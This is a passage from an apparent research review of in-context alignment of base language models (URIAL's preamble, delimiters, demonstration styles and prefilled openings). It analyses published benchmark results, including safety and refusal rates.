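These scores didn't drop when the written request for detail and an engaging tone was removed, which suggests that the request added little. The swap also changed other sentences, so it doesn't isolate the effect of that request, but nothing in the Llama-2-Chat version seems likely to make up for its absence.

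These tests don't show whether the preamble contributed to URIAL's 1.15-point lead over plain demonstrations on Llama-2-7B. All of them pair the preamble with detailed answers, and most use URIAL's own restyled ones, which already show the style that the preamble describes. The preamble might help more alongside short, plain answers, or the model might ignore it and copy the short answers. Testing URIAL's preamble with plain demonstrations would settle this, but none of the ablations here does so.

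### The preamble without demonstrations

The preamble has a much larger effect when it is the model's only guide to how an assistant behaves. In prompts with delimiters but no demonstrations, it raised the average by 0.65 points on the 7B model, 0.72 on the 13B and 0.83 on the 70B. Safety rose more than any other score and accounted for about half of the gain:

| Model, with delimiters and no demonstrations | Helpfulness | Engagement | Safety |
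|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.68 to 3.34 | 2.32 to 3.00 | 1.47 to 3.19 |
| 13B | 2.89 to 3.51 | 2.49 to 3.09 | 1.74 to 3.78 |
| 70B | 3.11 to 3.80 | 2.63 to 3.23 | 1.74 to 4.43 |

Without demonstrations, adding the preamble raised both helpfulness and safety at every model size. With delimiters alone, the models gave thin answers to ordinary questions and complied with many harmful ones, so the preamble could improve both. The five scores for ordinary questions rose by an average of about 0.45 points for each model, compared with changes of −0.18 to +0.05 with demonstrations.

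Even for safety, the preamble alone helped less than the demonstrations alone, which scored 4.75, 4.81 and 4.97 on the three models when used with delimiters. Written rules against harmful content evidently had less effect than a set of examples that includes one refusal.

The larger gains for prompts without delimiters, 1.19 points on the 7B model and 1.51 on the 13B, overstate the preamble's effect. They come from comparing the bare question with a prompt that adds both the preamble and the labels "Query:" and "Answer:", and the labels alone may make a base model more likely to continue with an answer. Huang and colleagues didn't test the labels alone, so the comparisons with full delimiters are the better guide to the preamble's own effect.

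With only the preamble and labels, the 70B model gave 161 empty replies, which pulled its score down to 1.74. Its replies averaged eight words, while those of the 7B and 13B models averaged 160 and 77 with the same prompt. Adding the hash signs and backquotes raised the 70B model's score to 3.81, and adding the demonstrations instead raised it to 4.77. The preamble helped once the prompt marked the answer's place more clearly, so the drop is weak evidence about whether the preamble's rules are useful. Huang and colleagues take the drop as a sign that aligning a model by prompt is somewhat unstable. Compressing the model to 4 bits might also have contributed, but they didn't run it uncompressed.

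### The effect of the delimiters

With demonstrations present, adding the hash signs and backquotes changed the average by between −0.15 and +0.06, about as little as the preamble did. Three examples in a row, each with the labels "Query:" and "Answer:", probably show the pattern well enough without the extra symbols.

Huang and colleagues also swapped these symbols for the start and end markers of ChatML, a format commonly used to train chat models. The swap never changed the average by more than 0.06. The best prompt for each model in that set used ChatML, and the researchers suggest that its markers show the boundaries more clearly. But the margins are too small to conclude much from.

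The delimiters had a larger effect on the 7B model's safety score. Without the preamble, adding the hash signs and backquotes raised it from 4.17 to 4.75. With the preamble, the score was 5.00 without delimiters and 4.97 with them. Replacing them with ChatML markers lowered it to 4.77, or to 4.61 with the Llama-2-Chat preamble. This small model's safety apparently depends on formatting details unrelated to harm. The preamble's gain of 0.22 with delimiters is about the same size as these changes, so it is less certain than the gain of 0.83 without them.

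Delimiters are more useful without demonstrations. Adding labels and delimiter symbols to the bare question raised the average by 0.69 to 0.86 points, depending on the model. When the prompt already had the preamble and labels, adding the symbols raised the average by 0.15 points on the 7B model, nothing on the 13B and 2.07 on the 70B, where they prevented the empty replies.

The labels also complicate Huang and colleagues' claim that the preamble is more important than the delimiters. They base it partly on prompts with only one of the two, where the preamble scored 0.50 points higher on the 7B model and 0.73 higher on the 13B. But the "preamble only" prompt contains the labels, and its preamble explains that queries and answers appear under them. It therefore serves some of the same function as the delimiters, while the "delimiters only" prompt contains no advice about how to behave. With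 demonstrations, the two kinds of prompt score within 0.04 points of each other at every model size, so the question matters much less in practice.

### Why another benchmark showed no clear effect

Zhao and colleagues tested every subset of URIAL's demonstrations on Mistral-7B-v0.2, with and without the preamble, which they call the rules, and scored the answers on MT-Bench. The preamble made no significant difference to the score on either turn. More demonstrations raised the score on the first turn and lowered it on the second.

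For prompts with demonstrations, this agrees with the Llama-2 results. MT-Bench covers coding, mathematics, reasoning, information extraction, role-play, writing, science and engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, but it has no risky requests and no safety score. In the Llama-2 results, the preamble's large effect on the 7B model was on its safety score. The preamble changed the other scores by at most 0.18 points in either direction.

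Zhao and colleagues also tested different rules from those in the Llama-2 experiment. They describe URIAL's rules as covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but the prompt they reproduce in full doesn't mention harmful content or declining requests. It lists tasks at which the assistant excels, such as role-play and planning, and includes a request for well-structured, comprehensive answers. This prompt looks like the variant without a refusal that AI2 offers alongside the safer one. A safety benchmark might therefore have shown no effect from these rules either, and we can't conclude from this test whether explicit safety rules are worth including. Zhao and colleagues say that safety is outside their focus.

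The missing safety score does not fully explain why the two studies' results differ. The rules made no clear difference on Mistral even without demonstrations, whereas without them the preamble raised Llama-2's ordinary scores by about 0.45 points. The decoding settings may explain this. With the repetition penalty that Zhao and colleagues used, Mistral-7B-v0.2 already gave fairly good answers by itself, so instructions had less room to improve them. Huang and colleagues mention no such penalty. The studies also used different models and worded the rules differently, and neither group varied these factors to find out which one matters.

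On Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, the chat version, Zhao and colleagues found that the rules alone lowered the first-turn score from 7.92 to 7.80. Adding one, two or three demonstrations lowered it further, to between 7.54 and 7.70. This model already behaves as an assistant, and telling it to do so did not improve its score on this benchmark.

### A preamble written for the model

URIAL's preamble is fairly generic, so a better one might still add something to the demonstrations. In *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models*, Singla, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo write and repeatedly revise preambles and demonstration answers. They began with 16 demonstrations, three from URIAL and 13 that GPT-4-Turbo generated. For each one, GPT-4-Turbo chose criteria that suited the question, graded the answer on them and rewrote it, and the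 best versions went on to the next round. The researchers then improved the preamble in the same way, starting from a line such as "You are a helpful assistant" and testing each version on sample questions that the base model answered. For each test question, they put the two most similar demonstrations in the prompt.

The resulting preambles address the weaknesses of a particular model. The one for Mistral-7B, for example, warns against repetition. GPT-4-Turbo judged the answers on the five ordinary scores of just-eval-instruct, and Llama-2-70B, again compressed to 4 bits, got these averages:

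| Preamble for Llama-2-70B | No demonstrations | Two demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2.02 | 4.17 |
| Written for this model | 3.63 | 4.23 |

The tailored preamble raised the score by 1.61 points without demonstrations but by only 0.06 with them. Part of the larger gain may come from getting the model to answer at all, since a score of 2.02 suggests that many of its replies were barely usable. On the base model Mistral-7B with demonstrations, the gain was 0.02 points. Mistral scored 4.03 with the preamble written for Llama, slightly below its 4.04 with the basic one.

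This experiment compares a long preamble with a very short one, but doesn't test a prompt with no preamble. It still adds to the Llama-2 results by showing that even a preamble GPT-4-Turbo had revised for the specific model made little difference to ordinary answers once good examples were in the prompt. Singla and colleagues left out the safety score because every method they compared did well on it, so they don't provide a second measurement of the safety gain on small models.

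## What do tone, list structure and length each add?

URIAL's preamble makes little difference to ordinary answers once the demonstrations are in the prompt, so most of the prompt's effect on those answers must come from the demonstrations. In 2025, Hua and colleagues changed the tone, structure and length of demonstrations one at a time. A friendlier tone made the model's answers more engaging, a three-part structure made them clearer, and extra length made them deeper. But each change alone lowered at least one other score, and only the three together raised every score.

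These tests add features to plain answers. Lin and colleagues never ran the reverse test, which would remove a single stylistic feature from URIAL's demonstrations. In the 2024 conference version of their paper, they change the number of demonstrations and swap in a different set of three. We therefore have to infer from additions whether URIAL needs its numbered lists or its friendly tone, and the RIDE results show that such inferences can be badly wrong.

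### Where the three styles came from

Hua and colleagues began with demonstrations in their original wording. They put one question-and-answer pair at a time in the prompt and measured its value impact, the average change in each score compared with a prompt that has no demonstration. They then read the pairs that came top on each score and looked for features that might explain the result. Three of the winners suggested the styles they later tested on ordinary questions:

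| Demonstration | Helpfulness | Factuality | Depth | Engagement | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making coffee in a French press, in seven numbered steps | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.59 | −0.70 | 0.85 |
| A formal letter to a landlord about a broken window | −0.04 | 0.37 | 0.60 | −0.83 | −0.67 |
| Ten bands similar to one the user likes | 0.49 | 0.81 | −0.25 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

The coffee answer scored highest for helpfulness and clarity, which Hua and colleagues attributed to its numbered steps. They took the letter's depth score as a sign that long answers help. The answer listing bands opens with "Sure, here are some related artists" and ends with "I hope you find something you like!" They identified two features in it, a human-like tone and a structure of introduction, list and closing sentence.

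One example per style is weak evidence, because the three demonstrations also differ in subject, length and kind of task. Separating these effects requires several versions of the same answer. The coffee answer scored almost as high for depth as the letter, so a numbered list doesn't have to be shallow. The letter also made the model's answers less clear, perhaps because the model copied the letter format for questions that didn't call for it. The band list names ten groups without explaining them, which could be why depth fell.

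### How GPT-4o rewrote the demonstrations

Hua and colleagues then took the 20 pairs with the highest value impact from UltraChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o rewrote each answer once in each of three styles (three-part, lengthy and human) and once with all three combined. The lengthy version had to keep the original meaning, and the human version used a conversational or first-person tone.

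Hua and colleagues tested each version on 50 instructions from just-eval-instruct, using GPT-4o as the judge. They kept these instructions out of their later benchmark tests. They calculated a style's effect by subtracting the plain version's value impact from the rewritten version's, then averaging over the 20 demonstrations. This compares each plain answer with its own rewrite, so the choice of questions can't favor one style over another. The preamble also seems to have stayed the same, since all the plain and restyled prompts they reproduce begin with URIAL's. This comparison is much better controlled than one between URIAL and a plain prompt.

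Hua and colleagues don't name the base model behind these results. The results may come from Llama-2-7B alone or from an average of the three models in their benchmark tests, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and AI2's OLMo-7B. A smaller analysis of the same styles, with five demonstrations from each group, uses only Llama-2-7B and also favors the combined style for ordinary questions. But they mention three base models in describing another comparison on the same 50 instructions. Either way, the results come from 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 or early 2024.

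The styles may also be slightly more effective than they look, because of how the 20 demonstrations were chosen. The plain versions were ranked on the same 50 instructions, so some probably made the top 20 partly by luck. Their rewritten versions wouldn't keep all of that luck, so the plain baseline is a little too high.

### What each style changed

These are the average value impacts that Hua and colleagues report for the 20 demonstrations in each style.

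| Score | Plain | Three-part | Lengthy | Human | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.26 | 1.19 | 1.60 | 1.24 | 1.69 |
| Factuality | 0.77 | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.25 | 1.26 |
| Depth | 0.19 | −0.42 | 0.42 | −0.57 | 0.74 |
| Engagement | −0.56 | −1.63 | −1.47 | 0.75 | 1.32 |
| Clarity | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| Safety | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Average | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 1.02 |

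Engagement changed the most. Compared with the plain version, the human tone raised it by 1.31, while the three-part structure lowered it by 1.07 and extra length lowered it by 0.91. Long or carefully organized answers without conversational touches read like a manual, and the model presumably copied that style.

The gain from tone is partly circular. The definition of engagement in just-eval-instruct includes having "a human-like tone", and GPT-4o had to write almost exactly that into the demonstrations.

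The negative engagement values also look too low compared with another test in the same paper. On the rest of just-eval-instruct, Hua and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B three plain demonstrations, one of them a polite refusal. Engagement rose from 3.66 to 4.00, whereas a single plain demonstration in the table above lowered it by 0.56. Unlike engagement, helpfulness and clarity rose by similar amounts in both tests (0.27 and 0.26 for helpfulness, 0.31 and 0.34 for clarity). The refusal may have made the tone warmer, or the two tests may have used different baselines. The ranking of the styles is easier to trust than the claim that a structured demonstration makes answers 1.63 points less engaging than no demonstration.

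List structure was the only single change that improved clarity much, adding 0.40. Tone added 0.09, and length subtracted 0.10. The result for structure is also somewhat circular, since visible structure counts toward clarity.

The results for depth are more surprising, because extra length raised it by only 0.23, while structure lowered it by 0.61 and tone by 0.76. Perhaps GPT-4o shortened the explanations when it turned them into bullet points, or replaced details with friendly remarks. Hua and colleagues don't report the length of the rewritten demonstrations or of the model's answers at this stage, so we can't check. With all three changes together, depth rose by 0.55, more than twice the gain from length alone. For the combined style, GPT-4o was told to make the listed points long and detailed, so the extra words probably went into the list.

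Every rewrite also raised helpfulness and factuality, which depend less directly on tone and layout. Helpfulness rose by 0.93 with structure, 0.98 with tone, 1.34 with length and 1.43 with the combined style, so length alone produced nearly all of the gain. Factuality rose by 0.41 to 0.60, and length alone did slightly better than the combined style. A demonstration about coffee doesn't supply facts for unrelated questions, so these gains probably come from answers that stay on the subject and use more of the information already in the model. The judge may also give polished answers higher scores for factuality.

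Compared with the plain style, the three-part style changed four of the six scores by at least 0.4 points, up or down, and a fifth score by 0.93. These changes cancel out in the average, which is 0.18 for both styles, so the average alone doesn't show that structure makes a difference.

Rewriting demonstrations about risky requests changed engagement and depth in the same directions, mostly by smaller amounts.

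### The combined effect isn't the sum of the parts

If the three features worked independently, the gain from combining them would equal the sum of their separate gains. The table compares that sum with the actual gain, both measured against the plain demonstrations.

| Score | Three-part | Lengthy | Human | Sum of the three | Combined style | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +0.93 | +1.34 | +0.98 | +3.25 | +1.43 | −1.82 |
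| Factuality | +0.41 | +0.60 | +0.48 | +1.49 | +0.49 | −1.00 |
| Depth | −0.61 | +0.23 | −0.76 | −1.14 | +0.55 | +1.69 |
| Engagement | −1.07 | −0.91 | +1.31 | −0.67 | +1.88 | +2.55 |
| Clarity | +0.40 | −0.10 | +0.09 | +0.39 | +0.62 | +0.23 |
| Safety | −0.09 | −0.01 | +0.07 | −0.03 | +0.06 | +0.09 |

The sum of the effects is far higher than the actual gain for helpfulness and factuality, and far lower for depth and engagement. These errors largely cancel in the average of all six scores, where the sum is 0.55 and the actual gain is 0.84. Someone who looked only at averages could easily conclude that the effects nearly add up.

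Structure and length each lowered engagement when GPT-4o added them to a plain answer, but adding both to a friendly answer raised it from 0.75 (tone alone) to 1.32 (the combined style). At least one of the two must therefore have helped when the tone was friendly. A plausible explanation is that a list seems impersonal by itself, but after a friendly introduction it suggests that someone took trouble over the answer.

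The helpfulness sum was bound to be too high because scores only run from 1 to 5. Adding 3.25 to the plain demonstrations' gain of 0.26 gives 3.51, which would be possible only if the base model's own answers had averaged below 1.5.

The rewriting itself could also explain the result for helpfulness and factuality. UltraChat's answers are not always well written. In the plain demonstration about the taste of durian, for example, several sentences begin with a lower-case letter, and the answer opens by saying that the writer has no personal experience. GPT-4o would probably have tidied this up in any style. Adding up the gains from the three separate styles would then count the benefit of tidier writing three times, while the combined style includes it only once.

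We can calculate how large this shared benefit, $r$, would have to be if the styles otherwise work independently. The sum of the three separate gains counts $r$ three times and the gain from the combined style counts it once, so the sum is larger by $2r$. For helpfulness, the difference is 1.82, so $r$ is 0.91. Subtracting $r$ from each separate gain leaves 0.02 for structure, 0.07 for tone and 0.43 for length. For factuality, $r$ is 0.50 and none of the three styles adds more than 0.10 beyond $r$.

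On this reading, almost any competent rewrite by GPT-4o makes a demonstration more useful, and of the three styles, only length adds much to helpfulness. The calculation doesn't prove this, since ordinary overlap between the styles would produce the same numbers. Hua and colleagues could have tested it by asking GPT-4o to rewrite the answers without changing their style, but they didn't.

### Predicting removals from additions

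Each single-style version lacks two of the combined style's three features, so the same data also show the effect of removing two features. We can compare these losses with what we would expect from the effects of adding each feature.

| Missing from the combined style | Helpfulness, expected | Helpfulness, actual | Engagement, expected | Engagement, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure and tone | −1.91 | −0.09 | −0.24 | −2.79 |
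| Structure and length | −2.27 | −0.45 | +1.98 | −0.57 |
| Length and tone | −2.32 | −0.50 | −0.40 | −2.95 |

Adding either structure or tone to plain answers raises helpfulness by nearly a point, which suggests that both are very important. Yet the lengthy style, which has neither, scores only 0.09 below the combined style. For engagement, the additions instead understate the value of structure and length. They suggest that answers would be much more engaging without these two features, but such answers are less engaging.

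These versions are the closest thing to a removal test of tone, list structure and length, but GPT-4o wrote each one from the plain original rather than by editing the combined version, so their wording differs too.

The loss from removing one feature is harder to estimate, because Hua and colleagues never tested two features together. Take tone. Let $\Delta_{SLT}$ be the engagement gain from structure, length and tone together, and $\Delta_{SL}$ the gain from structure and length without tone. The cost of removing tone is

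$$\Delta_{SLT}-\Delta_{SL}=1.88-\Delta_{SL}$$

and $\Delta_{SL}$ is unknown. Removing tone would cost 1.31 points, the same as the gain from adding it to a plain answer, only if structure and length together raised engagement by 0.57. That is unlikely, since each of them alone lowered it by about a point. If the pair did as badly as structure alone, removing tone would cost 2.95 points. So tone probably matters more for engagement in a fully restyled demonstration than its effect on a plain one suggests.

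On clarity scores, the effects of adding each feature separately come closer to the combined result, and only structure did much by itself. Its gain of 0.40 comes from prompts with a single demonstration, though, so we can't infer from it what URIAL's set of three demonstrations would lose without its numbered lists.

### Does the result depend on good originals?

Hua and colleagues also tested whether the combined style works only with carefully chosen demonstrations. They drew 20 question-and-answer pairs at random from each of their two source datasets, repeated this five times, then rewrote the pairs and chose the best set by the same process as before. With three ordinary demonstrations in the combined style, the average value impact was 1.32 starting from the highest-ranked pairs and 1.21 starting from random ones. Random pairs scored lower mainly on depth (0.73, down from 0.96) and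 helpfulness (1.84, down from 2.04), while engagement was almost the same (1.80 and 1.82).

The combined style evidently works even when the original pairs aren't exceptional. But Hua and colleagues don't report scores for the random pairs before rewriting, so we can't say how much the rewriting improved them. After the random draw, they also searched for the best set of three, so the 1.21 is higher than an arbitrary choice would give.

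A single demonstration in the combined style already averaged 1.02, so going from one demonstration to a selected set of three added less than the first one did. The pattern was similar in earlier tests of URIAL on Llama-2-70B.

### How much of it is length?

Length is hard to separate from the other features, because an introduction, a summary and a few friendly sentences all make an answer longer. In the coffee demonstration, the plain answer has about 215 words and the combined version about 370. Of the extra words, roughly 35 are in the introduction, 60 in the closing summary and 60 in the seven steps. The durian answer grows from about 100 words to more than 300.

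Other results connect length mainly with depth. When Lin and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations from three to eight, Mistral-7B went from 186 words per answer to 161, and its depth score fell from 4.18 to 4.05. When they used one demonstration instead of three, Llama-2-70B went from 171 words to 155, and its depth score fell from 4.30 to 4.09. The content of the prompt also changed in these comparisons, so they only show that shorter answers and lower depth scores go together.

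Hua and colleagues argue that their method improves the content of answers and doesn't simply exploit the judge's preference for long ones. They cite Llama-2-7B's results on the AlpacaEval instructions, where the set of three ordinary demonstrations scored best although another of their sets produced slightly longer answers. But the averages were 264 and 265 words, a difference too small to test the claim. The OLMo-7B results are better evidence, because URIAL's answers were longer than those from two of the RIDE sets and still scored lower, though the gap in length was at most 11 words.

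In the comparison with URIAL on Mistral-7B, by contrast, the three ordinary demonstrations led to answers averaging 277 words, against 197 with URIAL, and the longer answers scored higher. Length could account for some of that lead. Hua and colleagues don't correct their scores for length, as AlpacaEval 2.0 does, and they don't compare demonstrations of equal length in different styles.

Hua and colleagues also used a check that is less sensitive to length. They took the MT-Bench questions with a definite right answer, such as calculations, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge only whether each reply was correct. With the three combined-style demonstrations, Llama-2-7B was right 27.5% of the time across both turns, compared with 20% with URIAL. Mistral-7B rose from 32.5% to 42.5% and OLMo-7B from 30% to 35%. They attribute the gains to the three-part structure, which they think encourages the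 model to set out its reasoning in order.

That could be right, but URIAL's answers also have introductions, numbered points and summaries. The two prompts differ more in their questions and in how much detail they give under each point than in structure. The percentages come in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests about 20 questions with two turns each. If so, the gain for OLMo-7B is two more correct replies out of 40.

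### What the named styles leave mixed together

The three-part style combines an introductory sentence, a list and a closing summary, and its gain in clarity could come from any of them. The list may have contributed less than the name suggests, because some of the plain answers already had one. Hua and colleagues reproduce three of the original answers. The ones on coffee and on mining in Central and South America each have seven numbered points, with a topic, a colon and some detail in each point, so restyling could add an introduction and a summary but not a list. Only the third answer, on durian, changed from a paragraph to numbered points.

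Each version has both an introduction and a list, or neither. Headings, which appear in the SkillMix answers that Zhao and colleagues used, were not tested, and neither was the choice between numbered and unnumbered points.

The human style probably combines several features too. The coffee demonstration in the combined style begins "Sure, I'd be delighted to help", ends "Happy brewing!" and addresses the reader throughout. The greeting, offer of help, informal wording and cheerful ending could each affect engagement. Hua and colleagues publish the instructions they gave GPT-4o for the combined style but not for the three separate ones, so it isn't clear which of these features the human style included. The combined instructions also include an example answer about deep-frying a turkey, a question from the later URIAL prompt. That answer opens with "Hello!" and closes with safety advice,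 and GPT-4o could have imitated both even though neither is requested in the instructions.

The rewriting also changed some of the content. Hua and colleagues treat content as fixed, because changing it could introduce errors and would make the demonstration a different one. But the restyled coffee answer adds a water temperature of 200°F, and the restyled durian answer adds hints of almond and vanilla and a custard-like texture. It is hard to triple an answer's length without adding information, so the results for the lengthy and combined styles reflect extra information as well as extra words.

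## What does the opening sentence do on its own?

Hua and colleagues tested a human-tone rewrite that changed whole answers, so its effect on engagement can't be attributed to a friendly first line alone. Other researchers have isolated the opening by writing the first few words of a base model's answer and letting the model continue. Those words can determine whether the model translates, refuses or solves a problem. But the words that had these effects began the task or committed the model to refusing it, and none of these experiments tested a greeting alone.

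The first words could matter most because each token a language model picks depends on the prompt $x$ and on all the tokens it has already written:

$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The first token, $y_1$, affects every later choice, but openings differ in how much they restrict what follows. Few natural continuations of "Absolutely" decline the request. "Hello!" restricts much less, and URIAL's demonstrations use a greeting both to answer a question about renewable energy ("Hello! Absolutely") and to refuse a request ("Hi! I'm sorry to hear that.").

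### Where tuned and base models choose different words

The token comparison that led Lin and colleagues to restyle their demonstrations is the usual evidence that openings are special. It has three steps:

1. Give a question to a tuned model (one trained as an assistant) and record its answer, always taking the most likely token.
2. At each position in that answer, give the base model the same question and the tuned model's answer up to that point.
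3. Find where the tuned model's next token ranks in the base model's list of likely tokens.

A position is unshifted if the tuned model's token ranks first for the base model, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower. In an answer about who created Superman, for example, the tuned model follows "two American comic book" with "artists". The base model ranks "writers" first there, with a probability of 58%, and "artists" third, with 13%, so the position is marginal.

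Across 1,000 questions, 77.7% of token positions were unshifted between Llama-2-7B and its chat version, and 92.2% of the chat version's tokens were among the base model's top three. Only some of the frequently shifted stylistic words open an answer ("Hello", "glad"). Others start a list ("Here", "1"), introduce a refusal ("sorry") or lead into a closing reminder ("Remember").

The base and tuned models differed most at the start of an answer. Soon after the fifth token, the token the tuned model chose ranked better than fifth on average in the base model's predictions, and by the end of an answer the base model gave it a probability close to 1.

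*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) applied the same rank test to larger models, including Llama-2-70B and Gemma-2-27B. Where the base and tuned models disagreed, the base model was usually uncertain. Its top token had a probability below 0.5 at more than 80% of the shifted positions, compared with 11% of all positions. A base model could probably begin in many ways, and tuning makes one of them much more likely.

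### Why this is only correlational evidence

This comparison shows where two models differ, but it doesn't test how changing the opening affects the rest of the answer. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also gives a simpler explanation for the decline. The difference shrinks because the context grows, and by the twentieth token the base model has 19 tokens of the tuned model's answer to continue from. Any sensible opening might have had the same effect, with or without a greeting.

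The two models also received different prompts. Llama-2-Chat had its official template and safety preamble, while the base model had only URIAL's delimiters. Huang and colleagues found that a preamble changes a base model's answers a lot when there are no demonstrations, so some of the early difference may come from the prompt rather than the training.

Early differences also appear in mathematics, so they aren't specific to assistant manners. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning differed most from their base versions near the start of their answers to competition mathematics problems, with a smaller rise at the end. The paper links the early peak to the choice of approach. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated the rank test on reasoning and mathematics problems. For a model trained on example answers, 78.9% of positions were unshifted and 5.5% were shifted,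 close to the proportions for Llama-2.

Even friendly opening words may just be a habit. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) observes that instruction training makes models assign high probability to fixed openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" A large shift at the first token shows that the model learned the phrase, but not that the phrase improves the rest of the answer.

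### Supplying the first words of a translation

Writing the start of the answer for the model, which researchers call prefilling, tests the opening directly. In *Prefix Text as a Yarn*, Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2024) prefilled answers for base Llama-2-7B, mainly in translation. Without prefilling, the model often kept writing in the language of the instruction. Across a set of differently worded prompts, it produced the requested language only 31.8% of the time.

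The researchers then supplied the first one or two tokens of the translation, taken from an instruction-tuned version of the same model, a small translation model, or a dictionary. The scores below measure overlap with a reference translation, averaged over English–Chinese and English–Ukrainian in both directions.

| Llama-2-7B | Overlap score |
|---|---|
| Base model, instruction only | 7.3 |
| Base model, prompt ending in a label such as "Chinese Translation:" | 18.9 |
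| Base model, one token from a dictionary | 18.6 |
| Base model, two tokens from the fine-tuned model | 23.4 |
| Base model, two tokens from the small translation model | 24.2 |
| Fine-tuned model | 23.9 |

Just two tokens brought the base model almost level with the fine-tuned one. They raised its relative score, which included a second quality measure, from 52.5% to 98.8%.

Much of this gain comes from getting the model to start the task in the right language. The label alone did about as well as fine-tuning for translation into English, but much worse than the two tokens for translation out of English (11.0 against 23.0 for Ukrainian), presumably because the model switched back to English.

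The opening tokens also had to be relevant. In English-to-Chinese translation, the base model scored 13.3 when given the fine-tuned model's first two tokens, compared with 8.0 after a random Chinese modal verb, 6.2 after a random Chinese token and 7.7 without help. The useful openings were therefore part of the answer itself, unlike a greeting such as "Hello!"

Another of Zhan and colleagues' tasks comes closer to separating form from content. They asked the base model to label each word in a sentence by part of speech and supplied the first label. In Portuguese, fewer than 4% of the fine-tuned model's first labels were correct, yet supplying them raised the base model's precision from 39.8% to 49.1%. Even a wrong label shows what an answer should look like. But correct labels helped more, with those from a small specialist model raising precision to 54.5%, and in Chinese and Arabic the fine-tuned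 model's labels slightly lowered precision.

When the task was to summarize an article in another language, the prompt already had a demonstration, and adding the fine-tuned model's first two tokens lowered the share of word pairs matching the reference summary from 3.1% to 2.7% on Llama-2-7B and from 5.1% to 3.4% on Mistral-7B. Tokens from a small summarization model raised it to 4.4% and 6.2%. So the opening still matters when the prompt has a demonstration, and a poor opening can undo some of the demonstration's benefit.

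### Openings that refuse

Prefilled refusals had some of the largest effects. Qi and colleagues gave two base models 330 harmful instructions and began each answer with a short refusal phrase. GPT-4 rated each output's harm from 1 to 5, and the table shows the percentage that got a 5.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B, harmful (%) | Gemma-7B, harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
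| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The rate of harmful answers never exceeded 16.4% with any of the five phrases the researchers tried. They note that people who begin with a refusal seldom go on to comply, so a base model will have learned this pattern from ordinary text. An apology alone produced most of the reduction, probably because it usually introduces a refusal. Stating the refusal outright removed most of the remaining harmful answers.

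These figures probably overstate the method's effect a little, because they count an answer rated 4 as harmless. More importantly, all the instructions were harmful, so refusing was always right. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) used a prefilled refusal, "I cannot comply with that request because…", as a baseline for its own method, which mixes the predictions of two models. The two methods performed comparably on harmful requests and differed mainly in how often they refused harmless ones. A prefilled refusal pushes the model to refuse whether or not it should, whereas a refusal inside a demonstration lets the model decide when to refuse.

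### Openings that agree to help

Fei and colleagues come closest to testing a cheerful opening. In their method, a small tuned model supplies the next word whenever the base model is uncertain. In their example, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a team and 26 get called back. Llama-2-70B on its own immediately gave the wrong answer, that 21 students missed the cut. With the small model's help, it began "Sure, I'd love to help you with that". After the small model supplied "So, let's", it reasoned step by step and reached the right answer, 17.

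Across 11 benchmarks, help from the 7-billion-parameter chat model raised Llama-2-70B's average score from 33.8 to 57.9, slightly above Llama-2-70B-Chat's 56.7. The small model supplied only about 10% of the words, but they were spread through the answer. In the basketball example, "So, let's" probably did more for the arithmetic than "Sure, I'd". Fei and colleagues don't report a test with help only at the start.

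*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) ran a cleaner test on a much newer model, changing only the first token of each answer. The base version of Gemma4-31B solved 70.0% of school mathematics problems when forced to begin with its most likely token and 55.3% when forced to begin with its twentieth most likely. The instruction-tuned version did about equally well with every token tested. The choice of first token can therefore lower a base model's accuracy by about 15 points. However, the experiment ranked tokens by probability rather than tone, so the loss may come from awkward beginnings rather than unfriendly ones.

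The first token seems to affect some parts of an answer more than others. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) compared mathematics answers under different first tokens, such as "First" and "Okay", and found that a small fraction of positions accounted for most of the difference in the model's later predictions. Peaks in this difference were larger and more common early in the answer. An opening may matter mainly at a few points where the answer could plausibly continue in different ways.

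Longer openings have larger effects but are harder to interpret. In *Well Begun is Half Done*, Song, Wei and colleagues (2025) had a tuned 3-billion-parameter model begin each answer. The base model took over once it assigned the text an average probability of at least 0.8 over six tokens. The table gives the length-corrected win rates from their comparison with URIAL on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Base model | No help | URIAL | Opening from the small model |
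|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 2.5 | 7.8 | 20.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2.5 | 9.8 | 23.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 3.3 | 9.0 | 23.3 |

An opening that a small model wrote for the question clearly beat three fixed demonstrations, but it could be up to 512 tokens, long enough for a complete answer. Win rates also rose when the base model took over later, so the gain can't come from the first sentence alone. On school math problems, where the prompt already had four demonstrations, the small model's openings changed accuracy by 0 to 3 points.

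### Forcing an opening and showing one

A demonstration that begins "Hi, I'm happy to help" doesn't make the model begin that way. It only makes that beginning more likely. Let $p_1$ be the share of answers that open with the phrase when the demonstrations do, $p_0$ the share when they don't, and $d$ the effect of the phrase on an answer's score. If the demonstrations work only through the opening, the gain is

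$$(p_1-p_0)\,d$$

Forcing the model to open with the phrase measures $d$. Showing the phrase in demonstrations measures $(p_1 - p_0)d$, plus any effect on the rest of the answer, such as a warmer ending. With hypothetical values of 0.9 for $p_1$, 0.1 for $p_0$ and 0.3 for $d$, the product would be 0.24 points.

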